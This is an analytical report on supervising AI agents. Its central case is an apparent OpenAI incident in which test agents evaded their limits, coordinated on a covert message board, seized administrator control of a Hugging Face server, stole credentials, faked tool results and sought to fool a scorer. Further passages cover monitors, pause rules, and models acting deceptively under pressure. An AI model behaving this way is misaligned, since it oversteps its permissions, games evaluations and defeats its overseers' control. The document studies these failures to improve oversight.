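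One reason OpenAI does give is that the behaviour did not fit neatly into its categories of safety incident and security incident. Recognising it could take several kinds of specialist. A team that studies model behaviour might see agents passing notes as a research curiosity, while a security team might see an odd use of a server. Both would be correct, but neither team would have a clear duty to tell the other. OpenAI now plans to define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must take part and who may order a pause. This suggests that these matters were unclear before, at least for incidents of this kind.

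In July, the responders did find a familiar kind of security problem, an intruder with administrator control of a server, and they quickly applied the usual remedy. But that remedy was adequate only if the flaws in the package store were the cause. Another explanation was that the agents were persistently looking for ways round their limits, helping one another to do so, and had merely used these flaws first.

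If the flaws were the cause, the trouble would end once the responders closed them, but if the agents' persistence was the cause, the agents would look for another route. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. Soon after midnight on 8 July, another attempt succeeded, and by that afternoon the agents had a new message board. Someone told to look for renewed attempts could have learned within two days that the flaws were not the whole cause.

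As far as the published record shows, the leaders did not have the evidence against their explanation, so this was not quite fixation. It more closely resembles the telephone company's problem, where the engineer's explanation seems sound because the birthdays are on somebody else's screen.

OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It does not rank them, but it is now writing escalation rules for behaviours that include attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. What staff saw in May and on 27 June would meet both descriptions. The company also claims that its present monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI made this claim knowing what to look for, and it does not say how many false alarms the same monitoring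 would have produced in ordinary weeks. Staff who receive many false alarms may advise that nobody needs to stop, as staff did on 27 June.

### Two companies with halves of one story

Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own, began responding and announced the incident before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face's investigators also found the network name of OpenAI's package store and an outside account that the agents had used to hold stolen data. OpenAI's responders found the same account from their side. Each company therefore had evidence from which the other could have learned a great deal.

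OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact on 17 July, but it did not help, because OpenAI was asking as a customer whether its own data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI's responders told Hugging Face about the credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face could say at once that it had already replaced two of them. People who share only their conclusions, such as "we have had a security problem" or "our data may be affected", may never discover that they are looking at the same event. Sharing specific details, such as credentials or account names, lets them check for a match.

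Wijk and colleagues attribute the fall in activity on 12 July largely to the end of many agents' runs, including those of all the central coordinators they identified, and to the agents having found little of use to them. Neither company's understanding of the attack seems to have been the main reason it faded. The delay in understanding it also let agents based on a different model regain administrator control on 19 July, using material that the earlier agents had left in the package store. They could not have done this if OpenAI had understood and cleared up the July incident completely.

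### Why more people can slow things down

When information is scattered, bringing in everyone who might have some can help. But each newcomer has to learn what has happened so far, usually from the person who knows most and has least time to explain. A simple model with invented figures shows how quickly the time spent briefing newcomers can cancel out their help.

Suppose the telephone company's engineer would need 60 minutes to work out by herself what the agent has done. Helpers work half as fast as she does because they don't know the migration, and she has to spend five minutes briefing each one before anyone starts. With n helpers, the job takes

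5n + 60 / (1 + 0.5n) minutes.

If she writes one summary for everyone, and each helper then costs her only a minute of questions, the 5 becomes a 1.

| Helpers | Minutes needed with separate briefings | Minutes needed with a written summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 45 | 41 |
| 3 | 39 | 27 |
| 5 | 42 | 22 |
| 10 | 60 | 20 |

With separate briefings, she can use about three helpers at most, and with ten she is no faster than she was alone. The model overstates how well large groups do, because it leaves out the time needed to write the summary and assumes that the work divides evenly and nobody duplicates it.

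The agents had this trouble too. Within hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had found the board and written over a thousand messages. One agent complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and appointed itself coordinator. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. The agents also adopted code words for claiming a task or telling others to hold off. These conventions often worked, though some groups still came into conflict. For those few days, the agents had a common record of what each had found, while their supervisors' knowledge was spread across separate teams.

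Daini limited interruptions to its operators by controlling who spoke to them. Kawamura and Narabayashi describe how the emergency centre sent experienced former operators to the control rooms to relay information both ways. The people at the controls could keep working, and the centre got its facts from someone who understood them. The whiteboards let 250 emergency staff look up most of what they would otherwise have had to ask about.

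The telephone company could do this with a shared page that anyone can open. At a quarter past two, it might read:

| What we know | What we don't know | Who is finding out, and by when |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of customers have the same birthday. | Is 1 January 1900 an agreed code for "unknown"? | Database owner, 2:20 |
| The new database stopped rejecting records. | What supplied the missing dates? | Engineer, 2:30 |
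| The old database goes off at six. | Who can postpone this, and how late? | Duty manager, 2:30 |

Any of the three might see from the first column that the first two facts are connected. The second column matters at least as much, because people are reluctant to write down what they don't know, and nobody is trying to fill a gap that hasn't been written down.

OpenAI has adopted a rule that reduces the need for agreement. After a severe alert, the people on call may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags a concern. If both targets are met, an agent would run for at most an hour after the flag. On 19 July, the responders took more than five and a half hours from the first alert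 to begin stopping the tests.

The rule applies the first view's preference for stopping to disagreements between people. A team that thinks the alert is harmless has to prove it, whereas on 27 June the tests continued because nobody had made the case for stopping. The rule works only where stopping is safe, as it was in OpenAI's tests but would not have been with Daini's reactors.

### Using AI models to read the record

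By July the agents had written far more than people could read. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them several million tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), as well as about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files from the board. Even if each transcript had only a million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work, to read the transcripts.

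The researchers therefore gave the reading to agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits provided by OpenAI. The agents, which often directed other agents, looked for patterns and picked out passages for the researchers to check. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Much of it was hard to follow, and it often failed to highlight the most important findings, so the researchers had to rely considerably on the agents' judgement.

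Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves room for doubt. The researchers were slow to notice some of the agents' errors, and there are probably others they never found. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, so its summaries may portray the attackers too favorably or exaggerate how well they cooperated. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also based on GPT-5.6 Sol itself. The researchers did not catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

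Agents had faked tool results in at least 96 of the transcripts. The fakes the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but a careful fake would be harder to find. Many transcripts were also missing short stretches of activity, and the researchers had to reconstruct when individual actions happened.

Some of the conclusions are much safer than others. The researchers checked whether they had most of the relevant transcripts by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had written each one. From this they judged that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. Anyone with the data could repeat that check. It is harder to establish what the agents were trying to achieve, because that depends on how the reader interprets long passages of reasoning.

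The two published investigations disagree about what the agents wanted. OpenAI describes them as looking for the answers to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think that most of the attackers wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The difference matters in practice because better protection of the answers might remove the temptation for agents looking for them, but agents that wanted to fool the scorer would still have had a reason to break in. Both groups had weeks to think, and OpenAI drew partly on the outside researchers' work, but they still did not reach a single explanation. Supervisors who have half an hour should probably not try to settle what an agent wants before they stop it.

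At two in the morning, an engineer at the telephone company would be wise to let a model help her read the migration log. But she should ask it for things she can check, such as the first record with the false birthday and the log line just before it, because a fluent summary of what the agent was doing would be quicker to read but much harder to test.

### Whether a second view stays independent

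According to the studies that Massaiu cites, the shift technical advisors that nuclear plants added after Three Mile Island often helped the crew with its procedures instead of providing a separate view. This could happen because an advisor in the same room reads the same instruments and hears the crew's explanation before he has formed his own, and because a busy crew finds his help with the work more useful than a second opinion.

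The loss can be large. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a crew gets the explanation wrong in 20% of difficult emergencies, and that an advisor working separately would also get it wrong 20% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 4% of emergencies (0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose that the advisor accepts the crew's explanation in half of the cases where the crew is wrong. Both are then wrong in 12% of emergencies (0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2)), and the advisor prevents two-fifths of the crew's errors instead of four-fifths.

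At Daini, the second view came from people with a similar background to the operators. Teams with offices near the control rooms, led by people qualified as shift supervisors, went in to help check the state of the systems and of the plant as a whole. Kawamura and Narabayashi believe that this made the operators' judgements more reliable, though they do not report how many errors the helpers caught. Unlike a shift technical advisor, the former operators sent by the emergency centre brought information from outside the control room.

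In the OpenAI case, the most valuable second view came from Hugging Face, which nobody had appointed to give one. It had its own records and its own reasons to investigate, and it had not heard OpenAI's explanation of the July fault. The outside researchers were only partly independent. They took no payment and published under their own names, but OpenAI set the dates and scope, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. Their main tool for reading the data was one of the models under investigation.

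An organisation that wants an independent view should therefore care more about what the advisor sees, and when, than about his title. The telephone company could ask the database owner to write down what she thinks is happening before the engineer tells her. It could also give her the power to halt the run, because a colleague who wants to finish by six may overrule an advisor who can only object.

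### How to test what helped

In both Daini's response and OpenAI's late discovery on 20 July, people compared specific observations instead of general conclusions, and somebody had the authority to act on the result. Daini's staff agreed from the start that they faced an emergency, whereas OpenAI's staff agreed only after the damage was done. The two cases can suggest that these conditions matter, but they differ in too many other ways to show which condition made the difference.

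Researchers could test this with simulated incidents. They would split the clues among several people, as at the telephone company, and give some groups a shared page for what they know and don't know while others use ordinary calls and messages. They could also vary the number of responders, whether an outside adviser hears the group's explanation before giving her own, and whether the group must pause the agent after 30 minutes of doubt. Every ten minutes they would ask each person separately what is happening, what will happen next and who is dealing with it. They could then distinguish groups that agree on the right explanation from groups that agree on a wrong one.

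Some of the incidents should be harmless. Otherwise a group that stopped every run would get a perfect score, and researchers wouldn't learn how much useful work it had interrupted unnecessarily. The trial would also have to be fairly large. If 30% of groups reached the right explanation in time without the shared page and 60% did with it, researchers would need about 40 groups in each condition to detect the difference reliably.

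OpenAI could run an easier test with its own records. It could mix the observations from late May and 27 June with odd but harmless events from other weeks, remove the dates, and show them all to responders elsewhere who have not read about the incident. If most responders would have escalated those two observations and few of the others, clearer rules might well have prevented the attack. If the responders could not tell the two from the rest, OpenAI would need better evidence about its agents before new rules for passing that evidence on could help.

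## Do findings from reactors and cockpits apply to AI agents?

Most of the evidence for each of the four views comes from people who never supervised a language model. Nuclear operators and pilots work with machines that change slowly and follow known physical laws, and they train for years. An engineer who supervises an agent may have none of these advantages, though she has others that a pilot lacks. Supporters of trained judgement depend most on the comparison, because their approach requires supervisors whose experience can be trusted.

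### When experience deserves trust

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) examined when professionals' intuitions can be trusted. They expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments that exposed flaws in intuitive judgement, while Klein had helped develop the recognition-primed decision model from interviews with fire officers. They agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, which are signs with a stable relation to what happens next, and the person must have had long practice in it with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise develops only under conditions that researchers can specify.

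Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first they could not explain how, but researchers traced their judgements to real signs, a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. Stock traders do not meet the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Firefighters usually meet both, but not in a skyscraper fire where the heat shielding on the building's supports is unexpectedly damaged, because they have had no chance to learn how such a building behaves.

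Supervisors of agents meet the first condition only in part. A supervisor can learn an agent's habits, such as filling in a required field when it is stuck. But Richard and colleagues cite research in which repeated runs of language models varied substantially, even with settings that users expected to give identical results. New tools or instructions can also change an agent's behaviour while the model stays the same. Developers also replace the model every few months, and some of the habits the supervisor has learned may disappear.

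The second condition is harder to meet. Suppose, as before, that the telephone company's engineer supervises 150 runs a year and 2% go wrong. If the company changes the model every four months, she sees 50 runs with each model and, on average, one failure. The chance that she sees no failure before the model changes is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

She may also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, which spread the disease and made his predictions seem right. An engineer who approves an agent's requests and hears of no harm will similarly learn that approving is safe, even if the false birthdays reach customers' bills a month later and nobody connects them with her.

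The overseer also can't rely on how confident she feels. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how consistent the information is rather than how good it is, so people become overconfident when their evidence is repetitive and weak. Twenty reassuring lines in one agent's log are evidence of this kind.

Kahneman and Klein think professionals are usually expert at some of their tasks and not at others. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature better than hail. The engineer may be a beginner with this month's model and still be an expert on customer records, which have hardly changed in years. She can trust her sense that forty thousand customers do not share a birthday, but not her sense that the agent has stopped inventing dates. Companies that want supervisors with good judgement should therefore train them first in the work the agent does, because that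 knowledge will still be useful after the model is replaced.

### What differs from a control room

An agent's speed makes it harder to supervise. The crew at Palo Verde had hours to isolate the damaged steam generator, whereas an agent can take many actions while its supervisor reads one message. Richard and colleagues report that when people supervise vehicles or robots remotely, the time available to intervene is consistently one of the strongest predictors of how well they take over, and often matters more than experience. Training cannot help a supervisor who has no time to intervene, but a company can let an agent work quickly and still delay the effects of its work. For example, the migration agent could write to a holding area, and the company could release the records only after comparing them with the originals. The company could then catch errors before they cause harm, however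 quickly the agent works.

The engineer's job is also harder because she may run several agents alone, whereas a reactor has a whole crew. Comes (2026), in *Sensemaking AI*, points out that many established frameworks for human control assume one operator and one machine. Suppose the engineer supervises ten agents and each needs three minutes of her attention an hour. This takes up half her time, which is manageable if they need her at different moments, but agents that share a model are likely to have trouble with the same things. If all ten run into the new rule about birth dates at once, the last one waits 27 minutes for her.

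Reactor operators can also rely on physics. Water at a given pressure boils at a known temperature whatever has broken, which makes symptom-based procedures possible. No such law predicts what an agent will do when a database rejects a date. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that reassigns military units. It might move a maintenance unit between support areas, or move the unit that screens the main force an hour before that force goes into action. Both are reassignments, so a tester who samples one case from the category could miss the dangerous one. This difference puts the supervisor at a disadvantage when an agent has wide freedom. On a narrow task, she can check the work against rules that any correct result must satisfy. If the task is to copy two million records, the records copied and the records set aside must add up to two million, and every copied field must match its original.

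An agent often writes the record that its supervisor reads, whereas a pressure gauge measures pressure regardless of what the operators believe. In another scenario from Richard and colleagues, an agent maintains a picture of the sea for a group of warships. It chooses which sensors to consult, so it partly determines which gaps in the picture anyone will notice. It also passes its own inferences to the next watch without distinguishing them from observations. Using software to check such records is also unreliable. In one study that Richard and colleagues cite, changing an agent's written reasoning while keeping its actions the same raised the false-positive rates of AI judges by up to 90%.

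A supervisor who sees only the agent's log is therefore worse off than a reactor operator, but one with direct access to the databases may be better off. She can inspect any of the two million records with almost no effort, while the operators at Three Mile Island had no instrument that measured the depth of water over the core.

Nuclear operators hold licences and practise in simulators, but anyone with a subscription can start a coding agent. The Halden crews who made good decisions without written guidance had years of training, so their results are poor evidence about ordinary users. But an agent's supervisor could have a better simulator than theirs. A reactor simulator only imitates a reactor, while a company can copy its databases and run the same model on the copy. Because runs differ, the company would need 149 replays, each starting from the same saved memory, to have a 95% chance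 of seeing something that the agent does in one run out of 50.

The greatest advantage of someone supervising an AI agent is that she can often stop it safely. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) notes that in air traffic control, "aircraft cannot be parked or paused". A migration or a test of new code can usually be paused for an hour with no loss beyond the delay. The advantage disappears when an agent sends payments or controls part of a power grid. Where stopping is safe, the case for it is stronger than in a reactor, although agents' open-ended behaviour makes it harder to write procedures for what to do next.

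### A surprise in air traffic control

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. Real-time overseers watch a system while it works and can halt or override it. Systemic overseers look for patterns over days or weeks and change the system or the way people use it. Compliance overseers check that the organisation meets its legal and contractual duties. The framework came out of the same 2025 seminar as the report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues.

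One of the framework's worked examples is air traffic control, where AI predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, warns of possible collisions and recommends changes of course. Gaube and colleagues describe each layer's work in general terms, but a hypothetical unexpected event shows how the layers would have to work together. Suppose an airline adopts an engine setting that saves fuel but makes its aircraft climb more slowly. Nobody tells the air traffic service, so the AI keeps using the old climb rates. It recommends a course it calculates to be clear, but the departing aircraft will be lower than predicted when it crosses another aircraft's path.

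The controller compares the prediction with radar, sees that the aircraft is too low, and turns the other aircraft away. She doesn't need to know why the first one is low. She can also ask the pilot or, if the risk is serious, switch off the AI's recommendations for some situations and work by hand. Her supervisor can give her time for this by splitting a busy sector of airspace between controllers.

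But she may not see the pattern. If each controller sees three slow climbs in a shift, each may blame heavy aircraft and report nothing. Ten controllers would have thirty cases between them, all from one airline. The systemic layer is meant to bring such cases together. Its engineers log the steps behind each prediction, including the wind estimate and the assumed aircraft performance, and can replay an incident. Here they would find that the error was in the climb rate, not the wind estimate.

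They could not correct it at once, because changes often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident. In the meantime, they could tell controllers to ignore the AI's recommendations for that airline's departures. Compliance officers would probably get involved last. They would ask why news of the engine setting never reached the service and demand evidence that the correction works, and they could suspend the tool until they got it.

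The telephone company could divide the work the same way. The engineer would pause the run. Someone who sees every migration would find out whether agents had filled in required fields elsewhere, and a compliance officer would ask who had approved a run without an independent comparison. This arrangement suits unanticipated situations because the person on the spot only has to prevent harm, while people with more time work out the full explanation.

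The controller's other strengths are harder to reproduce. She knows how to direct aircraft by hand, and many air traffic organisations keep a basic backup system that lets every aircraft land if the main system fails. The engineer cannot copy two million records by hand, and she has a backup only if the company keeps the old database running.

Gaube and colleagues tested whether people could use their template to describe oversight in four fields, but this doesn't show that the template makes a system safer. Applying it to a hiring example did reveal one likely failure, in which two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Gaube and colleagues also concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many AI systems interact, so organisations might have to rely more on limits set before deployment.

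### Giving the unexpected to people

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes four ways of dividing decisions between people and AI in power, water, transport and other critical infrastructure. In the first, the AI acts alone where people are too slow, for example in balancing a power grid within milliseconds. In the second, a person watches during steady operation and can take over. In the third, a person must approve decisions with serious consequences, such as how to restore a service. In the fourth, called "human-in-command", people set the goals, safety limits and conditions for escalation, and the AI works within them.

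Sharma and Pursiainen would put humans in command of unexpected events. They expect that an AI system without adequate rules for a situation may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. But they also write that a person in command who is under stress makes more misjudgements, attends to fewer things and tolerates less complexity. Comes adds that time pressure and high stakes lead decision makers to overlook information, discard it or fail to act on it. After reviewing 101 articles on human-centred AI, Comes concluded that this research systematically neglects problems that combine complexity, uncertainty and time pressure. Designers who rely on people to handle surprises therefore have little research on how their systems perform in the conditions where surprises do the most harm.

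People can reduce this difficulty by making some decisions beforehand, for example in a statement of intent. On the night of the migration, someone at the telephone company would still have to settle conflicts the statement did not cover, such as whether to delay the billing program. That decision should go to the duty manager, who is not also trying to work out what the agent has done.

Sharma and Pursiainen recommend simulator training and exercises, and they expect systems to switch between the four arrangements as conditions change. But a system can't switch until somebody or something recognises an event as unexpected. The migration agent treated missing birth dates as a routine obstacle, so the run would have stayed in the arrangement for steady operation.

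Armed forces face the same choice. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, whose agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard and colleagues, who cite the announcement, doubt that an operator's presence amounts to oversight, so they do not assume that a human operator will deal with surprises. An agent that continuously reassigns units sets the pace at which officers must review its proposals, so they have the least time for each one when events move fastest.

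Richard and colleagues argue that if officers approve nearly everything, the system has in effect taken over the decision. They recommend recording when officers reject a proposal and why. An officer who has rejected nothing for weeks is unlikely to reject a proposal that nobody foresaw. The case for having people handle unexpected situations is therefore much stronger for slow decisions about goals than for rapid approvals.

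### Could the agent handle surprises better?

Handing unexpected situations to people makes the most sense if people understand those situations better than agents do. That may stop being true, and for some tasks it may already be false. An agent can read the documentation for both databases and test several explanations on copied records while the engineer is still logging in.

Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) take this possibility seriously in *The Boundaries of Automation*. They cite evidence that AI systems can complete longer and more complex software tasks on their own, partly because they have become more reliable and better at correcting themselves. They also do not treat people's present advantages as permanent. Anthropic's trial supports this position, since its classifier caught far more of the planted dangerous commands than the paid testers did. The agents that attacked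 Hugging Face also found ways round new obstacles faster than their supervisors understood what was happening.

Older research comparing experts with statistical formulas may not apply to situations that nobody anticipated. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared experts' judgements with those of formulas and similar methods. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in 8, and there was no clear difference in the other 65. But people can build such a formula only from a body of similar cases, and it works only while conditions stay much the same. An unanticipated situation may have neither similar past cases nor stable conditions.

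The best evidence against the agents comes from tests that change the task or add pressure. Richard and colleagues cite tests in which the user's goal changed partway through a conversation. Systems with high overall success could still recover poorly, adapt slowly or do a lot of redundant work. In other tests, many of the most advanced models broke their constraints or acted deceptively under pressure to achieve a result, and newer generations were not reliably safer. These findings may soon be out of date, and the tests did not expose human supervisors to the same surprises, but they do show that an agent that is good at getting round obstacles can still stray from its purpose.

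Fourati and colleagues add a reason to keep people involved that would still apply however much AI improved. In some activities, people do not fully know what would count as success until they have seen the options, which the paper calls target emergence. The telephone company may never have decided whether it would prefer a late migration or an incomplete one, because it never expected to choose. A better agent could describe the consequences more accurately, but it could not look up a preference that nobody had formed. The theory is about joint work in general, and it covers only part of the engineer's job, because some of the engineer's questions are factual, such as whether a customer was really born on 1 January 1900.

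A supervisor who understands less than the agent can still prevent harm if she can pause it. Suppose something new happens on 100 nights and the agent responds well on 90 of them. The supervisor judges its responses correctly only 60% of the time, so she objects to 6 of the 10 bad responses and 36 of the 90 good ones. The outcome depends on what happens when she objects.

| Arrangement | Nights that go wrong |
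|---|---|
| Nobody supervises the agent | 10 |
| Her objection replaces the agent's plan with her own, which works 60% of the time | about 21 |
| Her objection pauses the run safely until others have found the right answer | 4 |

With these invented figures, the company should let her pause the agent but not overrule it with a plan of her own. This would result in 42 pauses, 36 of them unnecessary. In an aircraft, where nobody can pause, a more capable agent would be a much stronger reason to leave the decision to the agent.

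### Evidence that would decide the matter

Researchers could give people and agents the same surprises on copies of real systems. In some trials the agent would respond alone, in others a supervisor could pause it, and in others the supervisor could replace its plan. If the true failure rates were 10% when the agent responded alone and 4% when a supervisor could pause it, researchers would need about 280 surprises in each arrangement to detect the difference reliably. Inventing several hundred surprises that really differed would be the hard part.

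Some supervisors should oversee several agents at once under time pressure. Researchers should also replace the model halfway through while keeping the task the same. If experienced supervisors were then no better than beginners at noticing trouble, their skill would have depended on the old model, and Kahneman and Klein's conditions would rarely hold for people who supervise agents. If they were still better, training would have lasting value.

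Simulations contain only the surprises that researchers can imagine, so companies would also have to share reports of real ones, including near misses. Gaube and colleagues describe air traffic organisations that log AI errors even when no safety incident follows. Suppose a failure happens once in 10,000 migrations. The telephone company, which runs 150 migrations a year, would meet it about once in 67 years, but a thousand such companies would together meet it 15 times a year.

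Each report should give the model version, what people first noticed, what they believed was happening at the time, and whether stopping the agent left the system in a safe state. Companies should also report how many runs had no trouble, so that others can calculate how common failures are. Where possible, they should take the facts from records that the agent did not write, or they will pass errors in the agent's account on to one another.
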